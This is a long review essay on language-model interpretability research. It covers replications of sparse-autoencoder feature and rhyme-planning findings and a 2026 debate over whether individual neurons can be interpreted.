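In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained such dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt reduce the results to two claims, that the features are interpretable and that people can use them to steer the model. Anthropic found features that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Nobody can inspect millions of features by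 hand, so a second language model writes the labels. To demonstrate steering, Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation and asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Claude's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so they used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and 32 ready-made dictionaries, one per layer, with about 32,000 features each. They had to assume that different models learn similar features, so their study tests generalisation, though they call it a replication.

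The basic results replicated in an open model. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to a text about a café in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences that were increasingly related to coffee. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but turning the feature up changed the completion to coffee.

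Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned this feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. Layer 18 had five coffee features with different labels. The researchers listed ten terms to suit each label, but the strongest response came from the matching feature for only two of the five lists.

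Steering was erratic too. Turning up a tennis feature a little changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only turning it up further produced tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6 and broken grammar at 8. These examples are weaker evidence than the coffins, because the model's output is partly random and the study used a single random seed. Almost any small disturbance might change the answer from baseball to soccer. Steering with random directions of the same size would have shown how often that happens.

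Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their results can't be used to estimate how often features fail. Their dictionaries were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest. Some features may only have been mislabeled. For example, "words containing 'coff'" would accurately describe the layer-29 feature. The claim that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features that can steer a model has therefore *held with narrower scope*. It is true of some features, but readers can't identify them from their labels alone.

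### Random networks and random dictionaries

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Adebayo's team had tested saliency maps on networks with random weights, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders the same way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a check, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, and the predictions fell to near chance.

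One explanation is that a random layer can pass on the structure of the text without computing anything useful from it. If the layer's input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a mixture of new directions with the same sparse coefficients z. Heap and colleagues also consider the possibility that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave the question open.

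The study did find a difference between random and trained networks that the scores didn't reflect. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score. The study therefore shows that a good average score is no evidence that dictionaries have found something the network learned, but it doesn't show that dictionaries fail on trained networks.

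In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the dictionary but not the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing the others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

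Dictionaries whose directions had to stay "close" to random starting points could still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in the main model tested, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. When the directions were fixed completely, which is a stricter test, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but a single feature still picked out a concept such as sentiment as well as one from a fully trained dictionary (0.70 for both). Training the directions clearly helps with some tasks, but not all the standard tests detect this.

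The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could compare the dictionaries with the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Those three designs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders, and propose requiring any new design to beat their random versions.

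### Other seeds and other sizes

The work on the weather model GraphCast did not establish whether a second autoencoder would find the same cyclone feature. In language models, a second autoencoder often finds different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, choosing the pairs that maximized overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

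The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but not all. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

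Features overlapped more between dictionaries trained with the penalty in the formula above than between TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of the first kind found over 90% of features in common. The greater overlap doesn't settle which design to choose, because TopK came closest to the truth in Korznikov's artificial test.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Anthropic had already reported that a San Francisco feature in a dictionary of one million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 to test whether larger dictionaries only show the same things in finer detail or also capture new information. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction. Some features improved it, indicating that they carried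 information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information.

Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features from smaller dictionaries at once, as expected from the blue-square example. When Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, it split "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These tests did not recover the set of true features that earlier researchers had conjectured a large enough dictionary would reveal. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task.

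A reply to this work makes the disagreement between seeds look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. As a group, though, they occupied a small set of dimensions that did recur, and each run divided up those dimensions differently. Anyone who relies on a single feature should therefore check that it reappears, which requires at least one more training run.

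Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly on practical tasks in results that Google DeepMind reported in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues list several more studies in which the autoencoders underperformed or generalised badly from one task to another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), still finds the autoencoders useful in particular settings for detecting concepts and intervening on them. The survey grades claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes, and a good label belongs near the bottom of such a scale.

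### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's next major study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), made a claim near the top of that scale. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a couplet, using a proprietary cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder imitates what the feed-forward layers compute instead of rewriting the activations at one point. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

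A model could write this line by choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write towards it. Lindsey's team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline, the token that marks the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the team intervened at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word at that point made the line end with the word 70% of the time. The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems, so Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

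*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) split this result into three claims and tested them on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open transcoders.

| Claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| Intervening works at only one position | Held in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme |
| That position is the newline | Not recovered: it is at or beside the end of the prompt |
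| The newline holds a plan for the rhyme | Not recovered |

In the first experiment, the prompts were poems that stopped just before the last rhyme word. Jacopin intervened at each position in turn and measured the probability that the injected word would come next. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 prompt-feature pairs, and in all 247 the effect was largest at the last token. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

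Finding only one position where an intervention works is weak evidence about planning. An intervention at the last token directly affects the next prediction, while an earlier one can affect it only through attention. Random features also had their strongest effects at the last token in most trials, though these effects were far smaller. In addition, there is nothing to plan when the model has only one word left to write.

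Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. Intervening at the newline now had a strong but brief effect. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the rhyme the poem called for. Lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these ended on the word "around". Without those, the increase was small enough to be chance. None of the other three set-ups showed a clear change in the rhyme either.

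For the last experiment, which needed no transcoder, Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin then replaced the newline's activations at every layer in one poem with those from the other, and Gemma 2 2B wrote the fourth line. The model adopted the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The newline's activations did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

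### Planning in larger open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of the planned word caused it to produce that word later (forward planning) and shaped the words leading up to it (backward planning).

Their simplest task was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The models had features for words like "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features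 by five made "an" much more likely. Doing the same to random features did not help. This is good causal evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

The evidence of planning in couplets was weaker. In the larger models, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, even the best model rhymed correctly only 60% of the time. The steering result counts as forward planning. But a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the words of the original second line as after the words it had written while steered, so steering had not led it to choose words that set up the rhyme. In most cases the model wrote most of the second line with little planning, and attention retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line near the end.

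Jacopin describes this study as reproducing rhyme planning. That is more than Hanna and Ameisen claim, since they conclude that even their large models seldom plan far ahead. Their mechanism would also explain why the newline swap failed, because the original rhyme word was still in the third line, where a model that looks back for the sound at the last moment would find it.

The newline does seem to matter in some models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could steer the rhyme by intervening at the newline in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active both on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, while a similar feature in Llama was inactive on the newline. The two models are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

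*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes at the newline with that of probes at the first position of the second line. The newline's advantage appears to depend partly on model size. In Gemma 3, it grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest model in each family showed a clear advantage. However, the model may not use the information that a probe detects.

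### A limit on scope

Jacopin's results don't refute the finding about Haiku. Jacopin estimates that the open models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and if planning ability grows with model size, they may be too small to plan a line.

The tools also differed. Lindsey's team started from a finished line and traced its ending back to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin had no software for doing this with the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose directions point towards rhyme words. Such a search mostly finds features that act just before the word is produced. The features Jacopin found were also inactive at the position where intervening worked, so "suppressing" them removed nothing, whereas suppression in Haiku removed an active feature. The newline swap avoids these problems, but it covers only one small model.

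Under Nosek and Errington's definition, whether a study is a replication depends on what its failure would mean. A negative result from a model with 2.6 billion parameters could not count against a claim about Haiku, but it does count against the broader idea that language models plan their rhymes at the newline. That idea has *held with narrower scope*, since steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B and fails in several other models. According to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the Haiku experiment itself from start to finish.

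### What outsiders cannot check

People outside Anthropic can send Haiku a prompt and read its reply, but they can't record or change its activations. Even with the weights, they could not repeat the experiment exactly, because the features exist only in the company's transcoder. They would have to train a new one, and if transcoders vary with the random seed as much as sparse autoencoders do, many of its features would be different.

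In Jacopin's tests, the largest increase in the injected word's probability varied by more than six orders of magnitude, depending mainly on the transcoder. Testing only Qwen3 with its newest transcoders would have made the steering effect look marginal, while testing only Gemma would have made it look dramatic.

Anthropic could fill some of the gaps without releasing a model. It could publish how strongly Lindsey's team steered and how likely the new ending was before steering, neither of which the team reported. These details matter a great deal. The best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25. In one set-up, injecting a different feature raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, but the injected word still had a probability of less than 1%, so readers need the baseline as well as the multiple. Anthropic could also run experiments on Haiku that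 outsiders had specified in advance.

Outsiders can't easily judge how typical the published examples from closed models are. Ronge and colleagues object that reports on sparse autoencoders tend to show the clearest features and omit what share are unclear. If the dictionary is open, anyone can sample features at random and count the unclear ones.

Open materials also make mistakes easier to find. An earlier analysis by Jacopin reported rhyme features active at the last token, but its code was reading the activations from the wrong point in the network. At the correct point, the features' activations were exactly zero. The error was found by checking which point allowed the transcoder to reconstruct the network's output. Anyone with the open model and transcoder can repeat that check, but if the Haiku study contained a similar error, only Anthropic could find it.

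## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders after mostly giving up on interpreting a language model's neurons directly. In late 2026, several groups argued that this was premature. If they are right, it matters less that autoencoder features vary with the random seed and dictionary size, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons.

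### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons why researchers moved away from interpreting single neurons. Single neurons fired on unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons.

The most famous example of a neuron responding to unrelated inputs comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article in the Circuits thread, also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The leading explanation was superposition.

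Suppose a network uses superposition to represent six features in a layer of four neurons. It can give each feature a different pair of neurons, since four neurons make six pairs. "Cat" might be neurons 1 and 2, and "car" neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 then fires on three unrelated things, and later layers can distinguish them by which other neuron fires. This code becomes ambiguous when features occur together. If all four neurons fire, the picture could contain the features on pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those on 1–3 and 2–4. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rare enough that they seldom coincide. The groupings are also arbitrary. The six features can be assigned to the six pairs in 720 equally good ways, so we can't learn how the network works from which features share a neuron.

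A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the activations are

h₁ = blue + square

h₂ = blue − square

Both neurons respond to both features, although the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Adding the two activations recovers "blue", and subtracting one from the other recovers "square".

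Neurons in language models looked no more interpretable. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write the neuron descriptions that Huang and colleagues then tested. The OpenAI team rated each description by having GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. He also recalls that Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and that the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

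Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported in 2021 that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, so even a plausible description might not hold for other text. For example, a neuron that responds to columns of numbers could seem to respond to football in sports reports and to baking in recipes.

Some researchers kept studying neurons and got more encouraging results. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed seven language models for over 100 features, and found signs of superposition in early layers but seemingly dedicated neurons in the middle ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. But the older view was still common. In the same month, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) called polysemanticity widespread and proposed a team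 of AI agents to describe neurons with several meanings.

### Rereading the old evidence

Cammarata had helped build the case against reading single neurons by co-authoring *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's description project. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In his essay, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that he and his colleagues misread what they saw.

*推翻一切！*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the two famous cases. The early researchers had relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures include many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. The team made the program follow the way real photographs activate the network, and looked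 at what suppresses each neuron.

They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round things suppress it. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including many cars. For superposition to explain that case, later neurons would have to separate the car from the combination, and Cammarata reports that none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

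The V-shape account is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other pictures. A round-faced cat should not activate the neuron, but a folded paper dart should. The team developed this account from the neuron's responses, so a fair test needs pictures that weren't used to develop it.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1, with newer design features but the same size and training data. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer made sense, but he judges 99–100% of those in the new versions easy to interpret. He thinks design faults made the original's deep layers learn badly, and weak tools made its last layer look even harder to interpret than it was.

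In another experiment, described by Leiphone, his team shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition predicts that unrelated features would share the ten neurons, but the neurons became more general instead. One "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This may be a lenient test, because superposition is useful only for features that seldom occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves. The network would therefore gain little from superposition in that layer, even if the theory is right. Shrinking a layer that detects rarer things, such as particular animals, would be a harder test of Cammarata's account.

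His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new inputs during training that are related to ones it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, because the link between them is visible only in the neuron's training history.

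Cammarata and his colleagues audited neurons in Qwen3-32B. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

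The change from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on one problem, because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed. A generous judge can also connect almost any two inputs by some chain of associations, so the word "related" needs a control that measures how often the same judge would call two jobs related if they came from different neurons.

### Goodfire's measurements

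In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this type of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts.

A neuron in such a model does two calculations on its input, called gate and up, and multiplies the results:

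activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. If the gate is 2 and up is −3, SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76, and the activation is about 1.76 × (−3) = −5.3. The neuron then adds −5.3 times its fixed list of numbers, w, to the running result. Activations can therefore be strongly negative or strongly positive, so the audit counted two poles.

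Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.00, this rise would typically lower a probability of 0.50 for the correct next token to about 0.47. That average effect is small, but it could hide larger effects on a few tokens. The loss would rise by the same amount if one token in 50 became 18 times less likely and the rest did not change, and those tokens might be the ones that matter in a proof or a password.

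They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" by function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and three tests checked whether the descriptions were any use:

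- A judge model that read the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone, in text where the neuron was strongly active.
- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

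The last test is impressive because a vague or mistaken description would hardly help anyone beat 10 billion tokens. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because, as with the monarch butterflies, rarity matters. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it is active, only 16% of the judge's predictions of activity will be correct. Random text is also easy to rule out. Distinguishing a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would show more about a Colorado neuron than distinguishing it from a recipe.

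The study includes random-direction baselines, which apply the analysis to arbitrary mixtures of neurons. These are essential because Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights can yield features with good descriptions. A neuron's good description supports reading single neurons only to the extent that random mixtures get worse descriptions.

### What a neuron writes

All of this mainly concerns what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the running result. Because w is fixed, only the amount and sign of what a neuron adds can vary.

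One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the apostle John as writer of the fourth Gospel. Its one effect on the output is to make the word "John" more likely, which connects the two cases. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks thoroughly polysemantic, and an automated description of those inputs didn't explain the connection.

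Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs on a larger scale with the J-lens, which turns a list of numbers inside the model into the words those numbers make more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, which answers the second of the old objections. On the third objection, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

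The 1% figure describes outputs, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. The "John" neuron, for example, passes Shone and Dunlap's test even though a hacking tool and an apostle share only a name. The count also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text, and that very noisy values at some positions corrupt the average. The J-lens also describes outputs in words, so it could miss part of an output that no single word expresses.

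Even if neurons are this readable, a network may still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the network's running result, known as the residual stream, rather than in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression. For example, in the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons, nearly 37,000 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, or 48 neurons for each number. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, the superposition hypothesis was partly right about language models, but researchers applied it to the wrong part of the network.

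### A smaller share, a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still grew about twentyfold:

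| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The group also found that the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons among those kept raises the share to about 18%. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

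Part of the selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router, because an expert that receives mostly one kind of token has little else to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

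The post's title overstates the study's result. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a clear function, so the result doesn't contradict Cammarata's audit. But it is evidence against the hope that readable neurons make a large model easy to follow. At one neuron per second, a person would need more than three days to check those used for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Explaining a particular answer might require far fewer neurons, because most may handle grammar or spelling, but the explanation would depend on choosing the right ones.

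### Are these the right eighteen neurons?

In an example of such a choice from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons makes it say "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

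Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect also held for reworded questions and new ones. By the usual standards, the selected neurons look like a circuit for capitals.

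Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same activations whatever the question, so they could not encode which city to choose. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on. Swapping in values from another question can detect this problem, which a control with random neurons would miss.

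The second experiment was closer to the riddle. The models answered questions in two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied in 12 activations from the question about the first step.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model then began with the in-between answer | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
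| Fewest neurons that reversed the margin for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each reversed the margin* | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

\* Out of the questions on which the full group reversed it.

The neurons clearly matter, but in many cases no single group of them is the only mechanism. Alternative groups were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed this only after looking at the data. Using activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin substantially, so part of the effect is disruption. The groups kept their effect when the same question was reworded but lost much of it on other questions.

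Yavuz found in pretrained models the same problem that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks. Readable neurons don't remove it, because two analysts could each label their neurons accurately and still report different groups as the cause of "Scar". Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and says the result doesn't refute the demonstration. The result also doesn't address whether one neuron has one job.

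### Order that single neurons don't show

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ask whether a network can be orderly when its neurons are not. They test this with double dissociation, a method from neuroscience. If removing one part of the network harms only task A and removing another harms only task B, the two tasks use separable parts.

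They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked at two that have nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They tried to separate the tasks by sorting the neurons into groups, by rotating the activations, and by applying a linear transformation that need not keep directions at right angles. In the small example with h₁ and h₂, removing either neuron damages both "blue" and "square", but a rotation puts each concept on its own axis, so an experimenter can remove one and keep the other.

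| Score for selective damage | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a looser linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two kinds of network differ only in the function each neuron applies to its summed input. Softplus squashes negative sums towards zero, while tanh treats positive and negative sums symmetrically. Someone who studied the tanh networks one neuron at a time would have wrongly concluded that the tasks were inseparably mixed.

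This shows that not all neural networks have readable neurons. It is weaker evidence about Qwen, whose gate uses a function closer to softplus than to tanh. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they used sentence averages from the next-to-last layer, while Goodfire studied neurons inside feed-forward layers. They also tested the separation by looking up similar sentences instead of by ablation. If Linsefors is right that the stream is compressed and the neurons are not, each group could be correctly describing the part of the model it studied.

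An older result on AlexNet is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's claims about vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and found that the components gave more complete explanations that were easier to understand. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, is an old design, but that answer would need checking with his tools.

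### Which texts, and whose judgement

In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a new form of Bolukbasi's problem. People want interpretability so that they can anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. After asking which documents Goodfire used, testingthewaters suggests harder ones, including random gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. The post also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation of what the model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt.

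This objection seems right, and the focus on strong activations makes it more pressing. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, but those percentiles come from a particular body of text. On unusual prompts, different neurons may reach their extremes, or the same ones may do so for different reasons.

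Well-known researchers were divided even before the November studies appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review* from 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic view of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone might label 90% of neurons and still be unable to say how they combine to produce a single answer. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far.

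Goodfire also has money at stake. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This financial interest is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the results, though it doesn't justify disbelieving them.

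### What outsiders have checked

So far they have repeated very little:

| Study | Published | What it measures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Goodfire's website | Whether the inputs that activate a neuron belong together | inneratom-ai plan a labelling study |
| Tigges and colleagues | Goodfire's website | How many neurons a model needs, and whether descriptions predict activity | inneratom-ai extended the first measure to other models |
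| Shone and Dunlap | Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog | Whether a neuron's output combines unrelated concepts | None known |
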